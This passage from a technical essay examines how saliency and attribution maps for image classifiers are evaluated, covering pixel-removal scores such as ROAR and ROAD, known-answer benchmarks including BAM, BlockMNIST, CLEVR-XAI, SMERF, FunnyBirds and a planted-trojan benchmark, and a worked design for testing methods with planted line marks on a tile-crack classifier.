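where xₖ is the photograph after k deletions and k runs from 1 to L. For L = 2, map A in the five-pixel example scores (0.40 + 0.65)/3 = 0.35 and map B scores (0.15 + 0.55)/3 = 0.23.

The averages over all 10,000 test photographs were precise, but the scores of individual photographs varied widely. To see whether the methods ranked in the same order on each photograph, Tomsett and colleagues computed Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 if the order is always the same and 0 if it is random. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value was 0.48, and it fell to 0.37 without the edge detector. When the removed pixels were filled with random colours, the values were 0.22 with the edge detector and 0.13 without it.

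A low alpha may mean that the score is faulty or that different methods are best on different photographs. Either way, a method's average score is little help in deciding whether to trust its map of a particular photograph.

The scores also disagreed with each other. The table gives the range of correlations across the five kinds of map, computed over photographs.

| Scores compared | Lowest | Highest |
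|---|---|---|
| Deleting the most important pixels first, with average or random colours | 0.57 | 0.77 |
| Deleting the most important pixels first, and deleting single pixels to see whether the effects match the attributions | 0.00 | 0.34 |
| Deleting the most important pixels first, and deleting the least important first | 0.11 | 0.77 |

The positive correlation in the last row means that the two scores tend to disagree about which maps are good, because a large fall is good when the most important pixels are removed first and bad when the least important are removed first. A likely reason is that some photographs lose their class easily whichever pixels are removed, so part of each score would depend on the photograph rather than the map.

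*Confidence-Controlled XAI Auditing for Pedestrian Detection under Domain Shift* (2026) reports that the deletion score depended on how strong the detection was before any deletion. Even among detections of similar strength, the scores differed between two sets of street scenes. Comparing two methods on the same photographs is therefore safer than comparing one method across two datasets.

Reversing the order of deletion also reversed the ranking of methods. When the least important pixels were removed first, the edge detector did best, although it doesn't use the network. It gives low scores to large areas of even colour, and painting over those areas removes little that the network needs. These results come from one network and photographs of 32 × 32 pixels, and Tomsett and colleagues present them as a warning rather than a general law.

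### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues tried to solve the problem of unfamiliar images with ROAR (RemOve And Retrain). ROAR deletes the pixels that a method marks as most important from every training and test photograph, then trains a new network on the altered training photographs. Because the new network was trained on photographs with pixels deleted, if its accuracy is low, the deleted pixels must have held information that the rest of the photograph lacked.

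They first tested this on artificial data with 16 features, only four of them informative, and a deliberately backwards ranking. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as it would with a good ranking. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until all 12 uninformative features were gone.

The full experiment covered photographs of everyday objects, birds and food, with five networks trained for each setting. Plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than a random choice of pixels. Ordinary SmoothGrad did no better. Two variants, VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared, did far better than random. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the noisy gradients before averaging them.

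One objection to ROAR is that the retrained network can rely on different features from the original. If every cracked tile also has a shadow, and the original classifier uses only the crack, a perfect map marks the crack. ROAR deletes it, and the new network learns to use the shadow instead, so accuracy doesn't fall and the perfect map gets a poor score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that redundant features can cause this, and suggest looking for a sudden drop in accuracy once the last of them has been removed. They argue that a fall in accuracy is still good evidence that the deleted pixels mattered. But narrow datasets contain many features that always occur together, so ROAR is least informative on these datasets, where a practitioner might most want an independent check.

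Retraining creates another problem, because the shape and position of the holes can reveal the answer. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a network trained to classify whether an object is on the left or the right. A good map marks the object, so the retrained network can use the position of the hole to classify the image. This could be a severe problem with fine details, since removing the pixels marked by a precise map of a crack leaves a crack-shaped hole.

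Their alternative, ROAD (Remove And Debias), fills each hole from the surrounding pixels and adds a little noise, which makes the hole's outline hard to detect. They found that this made retraining unnecessary, which cut computation by 99%, and made the rankings much more consistent between the two orders of deletion.

Both tests still favour smooth maps. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, blurred finished maps without using the network or the photographs. Blurring can't add information about the network, but it improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD result in 78 of 81. The shape of the holes probably explains this. A retrained network still reached 71% accuracy when they deleted half of each bird photograph as randomly scattered pixels, but only 28% when they deleted half as a single rectangle. The same effect may also account for part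 of the success of VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared, which Hooker and colleagues noticed tended to delete whole objects.

### Trivial maps that score well

A map that contains no information should score poorly, but on several common metrics it doesn't. In *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (2021), a random map had a better insertion score than input times gradient on three of the four networks, and a better one than occlusion on three.

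Domeniconi and colleagues examined popular scores for maps from the CAM family. Average Drop multiplies the photograph by the map and measures how much the probability falls. A map with a value of 1 everywhere leaves the photograph unchanged, so it gets a perfect score. ADCC was meant to prevent this by taking the harmonic mean of one minus the Average Drop, one minus the map's average value, and the correlation between the map and a second map computed from the masked photograph.

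A map with a value of 0.5 everywhere, apart from one pixel at 0 and one at 1, gets around this too. Multiplying by 0.5 only dims the photograph, which the network usually still recognises. If the drop is 0.05 and the second map is identical, then

ADCC = 3 / (1/0.95 + 1/0.5 + 1/1) = 0.74

On 1,000 ImageNet photographs and four networks, this map scored about as well as real ones.

Domeniconi and colleagues propose a replacement, ARCC, which keeps the other two numbers but uses ROAD in place of Average Drop. Their version of ROAD deletes 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the pixels and subtracts the probability after deleting the most important pixels from the probability after deleting the least important. This difference is close to zero for a nearly uniform map, and a difference of 0.02 lowers the harmonic mean from 0.74 to 0.06. ROAD and ARCC both gave low scores to all the trivial maps.

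ROAD uses only the order of the pixels, so, unlike ARCC, it can't distinguish a map with one sharp peak from a washed-out version of the same map. When Domeniconi and colleagues washed out a map, ROAD stayed at 0.71 and ARCC fell from 0.83 to 0.63. But ARCC is built to score small bright areas higher, so if a network really does use the whole tile, ARCC penalises the map for showing it.

### Broad maps and sharp maps

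Insertion and deletion can rank two maps in opposite orders even when the network behaves sensibly. Suppose a and b are neighbouring pixels of one crack and either alone is enough for a probability of 0.90, while c, d and e have no effect on it.

| Ranking | Deletion area (lower is better) | Insertion area (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| a, c, d, b, e | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| c, a, b, d, e | 0.45 | 0.63 |

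The first ranking puts one crack pixel at the very start, which is enough for insertion, but puts the other near the end. The second ranking places the crack pixels close together, so deletion removes the whole crack sooner.

*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) describes the same tendency in real networks, where spread-out maps do better on insertion and sharper ones on deletion. It favours deletion because the early steps, which matter most, stay close to the real photograph. Picard and colleagues found that about 80% of the insertion score came from images unlike the training data, while most of the deletion score came from images closer to it. The insertion ranking was also more stable across fills, which could easily be mistaken for reliability.

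Sakib and colleagues found the trade-off in segmentation too. As well as hiding the brightest 20% of pixels inside an object, they hid the brightest 20% outside it. Any change that this second step causes in the object's probability counts as leakage. For insertion, they restored only the marked pixels inside the object to an otherwise blank image. These are the results on SBD, a set of photographs with outlined objects:

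| Method | Fall from hiding pixels inside | Change from hiding pixels outside | Gain from insertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation times gradient | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| Hiding grid cells | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.10 |

The grid method was better on deletion and leakage but worse on insertion. A version of Grad-CAM, which produces broad maps, had the highest insertion gain, 0.28. The gradient methods' gains varied by about 0.2 between runs, so the exact figures are uncertain, but Grad-CAM also came first on PASCAL VOC. Sakib and colleagues therefore use insertion only as a supplementary check. Their leakage score should also be interpreted with care, because a map can score worse for correctly marking background that the network uses, such as the water around a boat.

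Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that these two types of score can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. They argue that faithfulness is too imprecise a concept to settle which score is right, so the choice has to depend on how the explanation will be used. An engineer needs deletion to check whether the network would still flag a tile if the marked crack were removed, while insertion is the better test of whether the crack alone would be enough.

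Neither score is an independent check on a method designed to maximise it. *PhaseWin* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of methods that search directly for the order of regions that restores the output fastest. For these methods, a high insertion score mostly shows that the search worked.

### What to report with a removal score

Every score should be reported with the fill value used, and it's worth trying at least two fills that suit the evidence being removed. For dark cracks, these could be the average glaze colour and a blur wide enough to erase the crack. If the ranking of two methods changes with the fill, the test hasn't shown that either is better.

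The number of pixels removed at each step must match the size of the detail. In a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, a detail of 10 × 10 pixels is 0.2% of the image.

| Share removed per step | Used by | Pixels | Number of 10 × 10 details that would fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8% | Zhang and colleagues, for fine-grained classes | 903 | 9 |
| 5% | Poolpol and colleagues | 2,509 | 25 |
| 20% | Domeniconi and colleagues | 10,035 | 100 |

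With steps this large, a map that ranks the detail first may score the same as one that ranks eight other patches ahead of it. The range over which the area is measured matters too. Suppose removing the detail lowers the probability by 0.8, and one map puts the detail in its first 100 pixels while another reaches it only after 1,000. The areas under their curves differ by only 0.014 over the whole photograph, but by 0.36 over the first 2,000 pixels. For a small detail, the score is therefore much more informative when the steps are no larger than the detail and the area covers only the start of the curve.

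An average score should also come with a measure of how much scores vary across photographs. The most useful measure is the share of photographs on which one method beats the other, because it compares the two methods within each photograph. It is best to group photographs that the network classified with similar confidence.

Finally, the same test should be run on maps that contain no information. Tomsett and colleagues averaged the results of 100 random pixel orders for each photograph. If the method produces smooth maps, scattered random pixels are too easy to beat, so random blocks about the same size as the maps' bright areas are a fairer control. A uniform map is an essential control for scores that multiply the photograph by the map. For scores that use only the order of pixels, a uniform map's values are all tied, so shuffling them produces another random map.

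Invented deletion scores for the tile classifier show why the controls matter:

| Map | Average fill | Blurred fill |
|---|---|---|
| Method being tested | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| Random blocks | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| Random single pixels | 0.48 | 0.70 |

With the average fill, the method seems far better than random pixels but hardly beats random blocks, so the shape of the holes could explain nearly all of its score. With the blurred fill, it beats random blocks by 0.24, which is much better evidence that it found pixels the network uses.

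## Testing a method against a known answer

A removal test infers what a network used from how its output changes when parts of a photograph are removed. In a known-answer benchmark, the designers instead build the data or the network so that they know which feature decides the output, then check whether the map marks that feature.

A hand-drawn box around an object isn't a known answer, because the network may use other parts of the image to recognise the object. Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022), in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, give the example of a network that recognises a baseball bat by the hitter and the glove. A faithful saliency map of that network would score zero against a box around the bat.

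Even with artificial data, a network may find a shortcut that the designers overlooked. A convincing benchmark therefore also needs interventions to check that the output changes when, and only when, the deciding feature is changed.

### Objects pasted into scenes

Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, pasted cut-out objects such as dogs and backpacks into photographs of scenes such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. Their benchmark, BAM, has 100,000 pictures covering every combination of ten objects and ten scenes. They trained one ResNet-50 to name the object and another to name the scene, then measured accuracy with the object or the scene removed:

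| Network | Complete picture | Object removed | Scene replaced with grey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the object | 91.1% | 9.7% | 93.1% |
| Names the scene | 94.0% | 95.5% | 9.8% |

Guessing would be right 10% of the time, so each network depended on its own target. A good map should give the object more attribution in the network that classifies objects than in the other. Yang and Kim compared six saliency methods with TCAV, which measures how much an output depends on a concept defined by example pictures. TCAV showed the largest difference between the networks, closely followed by Grad-CAM.

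They also tested the scene network alone, checking whether a region got less attribution when an object covered it. Grad-CAM and the plain gradient passed most often. In another test, they altered a dog's pixels until pasting the dog into a picture barely changed the logits. Most methods other than Grad-CAM and the plain gradient gave the dog's region much more attribution after the dog was added, in over 80% of pictures. This evidence is weaker than it seems because a faithful map could also fail the test. The dog's head might raise a logit and its body lower it by the same amount, and BAM keeps only positive attributions.

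BAM also varies how informative a feature is. Yang and Kim pasted a dog into every picture of one scene class, then of two, and so on up to all ten, and trained a network on each set. The dog becomes less useful for identifying the scene as more classes contain it, and is useless when all ten do. When up to six classes had the dog, removing it from pictures of bamboo forests lowered accuracy by 14 to 21 percentage points. With seven or more, accuracy changed by at most 2 points. This looks more like a step than a gradual decline, so the correlation in the data is a poor guide to how much a network relies on a feature. Among the saliency methods, Grad-CAM best tracked changes in the dog's importance, while guided backpropagation outlined the dog even when it mattered little.

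### A block that carries no signal

BlockMNIST tests whether a saliency map leaves out irrelevant parts of an image. In *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) made each image by stacking a handwritten 0 or 1 and a meaningless square pattern in random order. A fully connected network and a ResNet-18 identified the digit with 99.99% accuracy. Blanking the pattern changed almost none of their predictions, yet plain-gradient maps highlighted both the digit and the pattern.

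A network with two inputs shows how this can happen. Let x₁ and x₂ be the signals from the top and bottom blocks, where a digit gives 1 or −1 and anything else gives 0. The score S = x₁ + x₂ has the right sign wherever the digit is. If a digit at the top gives 1, the input is (1, 0), but the gradient is (1, 1), because a digit at the bottom would also change the score. The gradient correctly measures how sensitive the score is to each input, but a saliency map based on it would highlight both blocks equally, even though only the top one contains a digit.

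Shah and colleagues proved a more general result for very wide networks with one hidden layer. If a picture has ten blocks and the signal can appear in any of the first five, there is a network that separates the classes as widely as possible. Its gradient is equally large in all five of those blocks, wherever the signal is, and zero in the other five.

Input times gradient would fix the two-number example but not BlockMNIST, because the square pattern there isn't zero. Integrated gradients, SmoothGrad, guided backpropagation, occlusion and LRP also marked the pattern. Adversarial training, which makes a network resist small changes to its input, removed the fault for every method except LRP.

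Fixing the digit at the top also produced cleaner maps, again except for LRP on the ResNet-18. But networks trained that way were only about 55% accurate when the digit moved to the bottom. A map from a dataset of centred objects may therefore be clean partly because the objects never move.

The check on BlockMNIST could be stricter. If the square pattern raised the gap between the logits from 7 to 8, blanking it wouldn't change the prediction, but a faithful map would still mark it faintly. Researchers should therefore record logits as well as predicted classes when they run an intervention.

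### Questions about rendered scenes

Pictures with several objects allow a harder test, in which the map has to highlight the right one. Arras, Osman and Samek (2020) present such a test, CLEVR-XAI, in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*. Each picture shows three to ten simple shapes on a grey surface. The network receives the picture and a question such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?". It processes the picture with convolutions and the question with a recurrent network, then concatenates the results.

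Arras and colleagues scored ten methods by the share of attribution that fell on the object each question was about. The table gives average shares for simple questions that the network answered correctly. "Large" objects cover more than 1,000 pixels.

| Method | On the right object | On the right object, if large | On any object |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.97 |
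| SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Plain gradient | 0.49 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.29 | 0.32 |

Every method scored higher on large objects, but object size alone explains part of the difference. A completely uniform map would get a score equal to the fraction of the picture the object covers, which is greater for a large object.

Dividing the first column by the last gives a rough measure of how well a method distinguished between objects. For guided backpropagation, about 81% of the attribution on objects was on the right one, compared with 28% for Grad-CAM. The randomisation tests gave the opposite result, as guided backpropagation failed them and Grad-CAM passed. Arras and colleagues think randomisation tests are too far removed from the real prediction to rank methods. But the results are compatible, because a map can change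 when the weights change and still mark the wrong place.

They also contradict BAM's results, where Grad-CAM did well. A likely reason is that the network combines pairs of positions with the question after its last convolution, so the gradient can differ from one position to the next, and Grad-CAM averages those differences away. BAM's objects were also large, at a third to a half of the scene, which suits a coarse map.

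The scores are probably optimistic for most methods, because Arras and colleagues used the benchmark itself to choose each method's settings. Integrated gradients scored 0.71 with an average-colour baseline and only 0.27 with a black one. Someone applying these methods to ordinary photographs can't choose settings this way, because there is no known correct explanation to compare against.

The known answer is also less certain in CLEVR-XAI than in BAM, because Arras and colleagues did not change the objects to test whether the network relied on them. To find the tiny cyan sphere, the network might legitimately check the other shapes. However, they repeated the test on questions about colour, where only the object itself shows the answer, and the scores barely changed.

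### Rules that combine features

Kim and colleagues' benchmark, SMERF, controls how complicated the network's reasoning is. Its 64 × 64 pictures have a black background and can contain a letter A or B, a 10 × 10 box and a 4 × 4 box. A simple rule might give the label 1 if the large box is present. Under a more complex rule, the label might depend on the small box if the large box is present, and on the letter if it isn't. The network has to be almost perfectly accurate on unseen pictures of every combination of these objects, which shows that its predictions follow the rule.

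With simple rules, most methods put more than half of their attribution on the right object, but the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, guided backpropagation and the similar DeconvNet did not. With complex rules, most methods averaged less than half, and integrated gradients, LRP and DeepLIFT averaged only slightly more than half. Maps from integrated gradients marked nearly every object under every rule, so no one could have worked out from the maps alone which rule the network had learned. Extra objects lowered the scores even when the rule stayed simple.

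Some of the drop occurs because a saliency map can't mark something that is missing from the picture. Under the complex rule above, a picture with a large box and no small box gets the label 0 because the small box is missing. The small box has no pixels to mark, so the benchmark requires the map to mark the large one. A map that marked nothing strongly would fail, although it is hard to say what it should have shown instead.

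### Removable body parts

Removing part of a photograph usually creates an image unlike the training data. In *FunnyBirds*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) solved this by training networks on incomplete birds too. They rendered 50 invented bird species, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, feet, wings and tail, and removed random parts from half of the 50,000 training pictures. Because the training data includes birds with missing parts, the change in a network's logit when the tail is removed is better evidence of how much the tail mattered.

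Six tests compare the map with the effects of removing parts. They check, for example, whether the parts that the map marks are enough to preserve the prediction, and whether maps for two species mark the parts that belong to each. Hesse and colleagues tested 24 combinations of method and network. These are some of the average scores, where 1 is perfect:

| Method | VGG16 | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
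|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| RISE | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Input times gradient | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.57 |

Grad-CAM ranked first on VGG16, whose layers form a single chain, but its score was 0.17 lower on ResNet-50, which branches at its skip connections. In a check with two other methods, retraining the networks changed the average score by at most 0.039, so random variation in training is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Skip connections may not explain all of it either, because the two networks also differ in depth and in their final layers.

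All the methods were much better at finding the relevant parts than at ranking them, a weakness that doesn't show in the averages. One of the six tests ranks the parts by attribution and by the effect of removing them, then converts the average rank correlation ρ into a score of ½ + ρ/2, so a random ranking scores 0.5. Grad-CAM's score of 0.55 on ResNet-50 corresponds to a correlation of only 0.10, and the best score in the study, 0.79 for RISE on the transformer, corresponds to 0.58.

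Like occlusion, this test can still give wrong results when evidence is redundant. If either the beak or the tail is enough to identify a species, the test may rate both as unimportant.

### Planted trojans

BAM, BlockMNIST, CLEVR-XAI, SMERF and FunnyBirds all test explanations of particular inputs. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper and colleagues, 2023) also tests pictures made by activation maximisation and related methods. Its benchmark uses a network with planted trojans, which are hidden rules that make the network give a chosen answer whenever a certain trigger appears. The designers know the triggers, so they can check whether a method helps people discover them.

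Casper and colleagues used 12 trojans of three types. They first tried 16 saliency methods under ideal conditions, with pictures that contained the trigger, but the methods still often failed to reveal it. They then tested seven methods that synthesise pictures. Unlike dataset examples, these methods can in principle show a trigger that appears in none of the available photographs.

The benchmark measures whether a person can identify the trigger from a picture, which is different from scoring the map itself. A person might fail to recognise a trigger that the picture shows accurately, or guess it from an ambiguous picture. The benchmark is therefore a good test of whether a tool helps with debugging, but it is less informative about why a tool failed.

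### What the benchmarks cover

The table shows what each benchmark varies. A dash means that it doesn't vary that condition.

| Benchmark | Architecture | Variety of the data | Size of the deciding feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAM | – | Number of scene classes that contain the dog | Scale of large objects |
| BlockMNIST | Fully connected network, ResNet-18 | Fixed or random position of the digit | – |
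| CLEVR-XAI | – | – | Separate scores for large objects |
| SMERF | Small convolutional network, AlexNet, VGG16 | Black or photographic backgrounds | 10 × 10 and 4 × 4 boxes swap roles between rules |
| FunnyBirds | VGG16, ResNet-50, vision transformer and others | – | – |
| Planted trojans | – | – | – |

None of the six removes the branches from a network while keeping everything else the same, or sends the deciding feature through a known branch, so they can't show whether branching itself causes a method to fail. None includes a U-Net or a Siamese network. CLEVR-XAI has a network with two inputs but scores only the map for the picture. None of the six reduces the variety of the training data and the size of a detail together, or controls the width of a detail down to one or two pixels.

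In 2026, Elisha and colleagues compared ten methods on four architectures and three datasets. Their framework covers more networks than most of these benchmarks, but they scored the maps by masking pixels, which doesn't provide a known answer to test against.

### Planting a mark

Someone who depends on a combination that the benchmarks leave out can build a test for it. For the tile classifier, the deciding feature could be a short dark line, since cracks are thin and dark too:

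1. Draw four lines of equal length at random places on every photograph. Make one diagonal and the others horizontal or vertical.
2. Replace the labels. The new label depends only on which way the diagonal slopes, and the slope is random, whatever the tile looks like.
3. Train the network on the new labels. Switch off any random mirroring or rotation of the photographs, since it could reverse the slope.
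4. On new photographs, reverse the slope and record the change in the logits. Then restore it, and turn one of the other lines or put the lines on a different tile.
5. If only the slope matters, compute the maps for the predicted label. Count a hit when the square around the diagonal gets more positive attribution than the square around any other line.

This design avoids several problems in the published benchmarks. Every photograph contains a line that the map should mark, so the correct answer never depends on something missing. The altered photographs in step 4 are the same kind of image as the training data. A map that marks every dark line equally gains no advantage, because it does not favour the diagonal.

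A map that doesn't depend on the network should be strongest on the diagonal about 25% of the time. The true rate may differ, since an edge detector might respond more strongly to diagonals, so the rate is worth measuring with maps from a network with random weights. On a coarse map, the lines should start at least two cells apart. Moving them closer then shows the distance at which the map no longer distinguishes them.

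### A worked example

Suppose someone runs this test with four line lengths, training one network for each and scoring 200 photographs. All the counts are invented.

| Length of line | Predictions that flip when the slope reverses | Hits out of 200 | Hit rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 pixels | 100% | 176 | 88% | 83% to 92% |
| 8 pixels | 100% | 150 | 75% | 69% to 80% |
| 4 pixels | 98% | 92 | 46% | 39% to 53% |
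| 2 pixels | 11% | 58 | 29% | 23% to 36% |

With random weights, the maps score 54 hits, or 27%, with an interval of 21% to 34%. The intervals come from Wilson's formula, which works better than the usual approximation when a rate is close to 0 or 1:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the hit rate, n the number of photographs and z = 1.96.

The method finds the 16-pixel and 8-pixel lines reliably. At 4 pixels, it beats chance but misses the line more than half of the time, which is a real failure because the network almost always uses the line. The method does even worse at 2 pixels, but that result isn't evidence against it. Reversing the slope of the 2-pixel line rarely changes the prediction, so the network never properly learned to use the line, and there is no known answer to test the map against.

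These intervals describe only the variation between photographs. Suppose five networks trained on 8-pixel lines with different random seeds have hit rates of 75%, 71%, 78%, 52% and 74%. The average is 70%, and the 95% interval for networks trained this way is about 57% to 83%, even though the test used 1,000 photographs in total. Testing more photographs on one network would not show how much the hit rate varies between seeds.

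### Adding a misleading background

To imitate a narrow dataset, the bench under the tile can be made to match the slope in some of the training photographs, with grey for one slope and white for the other. The network may then use the bench, the line or both. As BAM's sudden step suggests, the correlation alone won't reveal the mixture, so each effect has to be measured by changing the line and the bench separately. In this example, also invented, the effects are changes in the difference between the two logits:

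| Photographs in which the bench matches the slope | Effect of the line | Effect of the bench | Line's true share | Line's share in the map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 0 | 100% | 90% |
| 75% | 9 | 1 | 90% | 84% |
| 95% | 6 | 4 | 60% | 81% |

The map is nearly right at 50%, where the bench is uninformative, but at 95% it greatly overstates the line's importance and hides most of the network's dependence on the bench. A test with only uninformative backgrounds would have missed this error.

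The comparison suits methods that divide the score, such as integrated gradients with the fully altered photograph as the baseline. It also assumes the two effects are additive. If changing the line and the bench together shifts the difference by much more or less than the sum of their separate effects, the effects interact and there is no single correct share for each.

### Sending the mark through one branch

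One can test a method on a network with two separate inputs by putting the diagonal in one photograph and only horizontal and vertical lines in the other. The method should then attribute the slope entirely to the photograph with the diagonal. Training another network with the roles swapped shows whether the method favours one input.

Parallel branches inside a network are harder to separate because they receive the same activations. One solution is to make two copies of each photograph, a marked copy with the diagonal line and a plain copy with a horizontal line instead. The shared layers process both copies, then pass the marked copy's activations to one branch and the plain copy's to the other, during both training and testing. As before, reversing the diagonal's slope in the marked copy should flip the prediction, but rotating the line in the plain copy should not.

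The method now produces a map for each copy, and the plain copy contains nothing that decides the answer. If the horizontal line in the plain copy gets substantial attribution, the method is assigning relevance to the wrong branch. LRP with symmetric splitting could fail in this way. Repeating the test with the copies exchanged, and at one merge at a time, shows where the error arises. On a U-Net, the same substitution can test the skip connections separately from the path through the bottleneck.

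This procedure changes how the network works, so it tests how the method handles a merge, not how the original network divides work between its branches.

### Do the results carry over?

A planted line is simpler than a crack, so a method that finds the line may miss the crack. Yang and Kim accept that success on BAM does not guarantee success on real photographs, but argue that a method that fails an easy test will probably fail harder ones. SMERF offers some support for this, since the worst scores fell further, even for simple rules, when Kim and colleagues replaced the black background with photographs of baseball stadiums. Kim and colleagues regard their results as a rough upper limit on how well a method will do in practice.

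A method could fail a planted test and still do well on photographs in which the object never moves, since gradient maps failed on BlockMNIST when the digit moved around but succeeded when it stayed in place. Grad-CAM had opposite results on BAM and CLEVR-XAI, so a ranking may not carry over even from one benchmark to another. These results are a reason to test a method on the intended architecture with a feature of the right size, rather than rely on its published rank.

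The planted feature can also be more natural than a drawn line. Someone could cut cracks from photographs of damaged tiles, paste them onto photographs of sound ones and let the direction of one crack decide the label. The pasted cracks should have the same contrast as real ones, and every photograph needs pasted distractors, or the network could recognise the deciding crack by its pasted edges. If the hit rate falls from 75% with drawn lines to 40% with pasted cracks, the lower figure is the better guide to how the method will perform on cracked tiles.

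The network in the test also differs from the one in use because it has learned to recognise slopes rather than damage. Training a single network to do both, with separate outputs for the slope and the three tile classes, lets the test cover layers that the damage classifier also uses. The network's accuracy on sound, chipped and cracked tiles should stay about the same as before. Even then, it may handle a crack differently from a planted mark.
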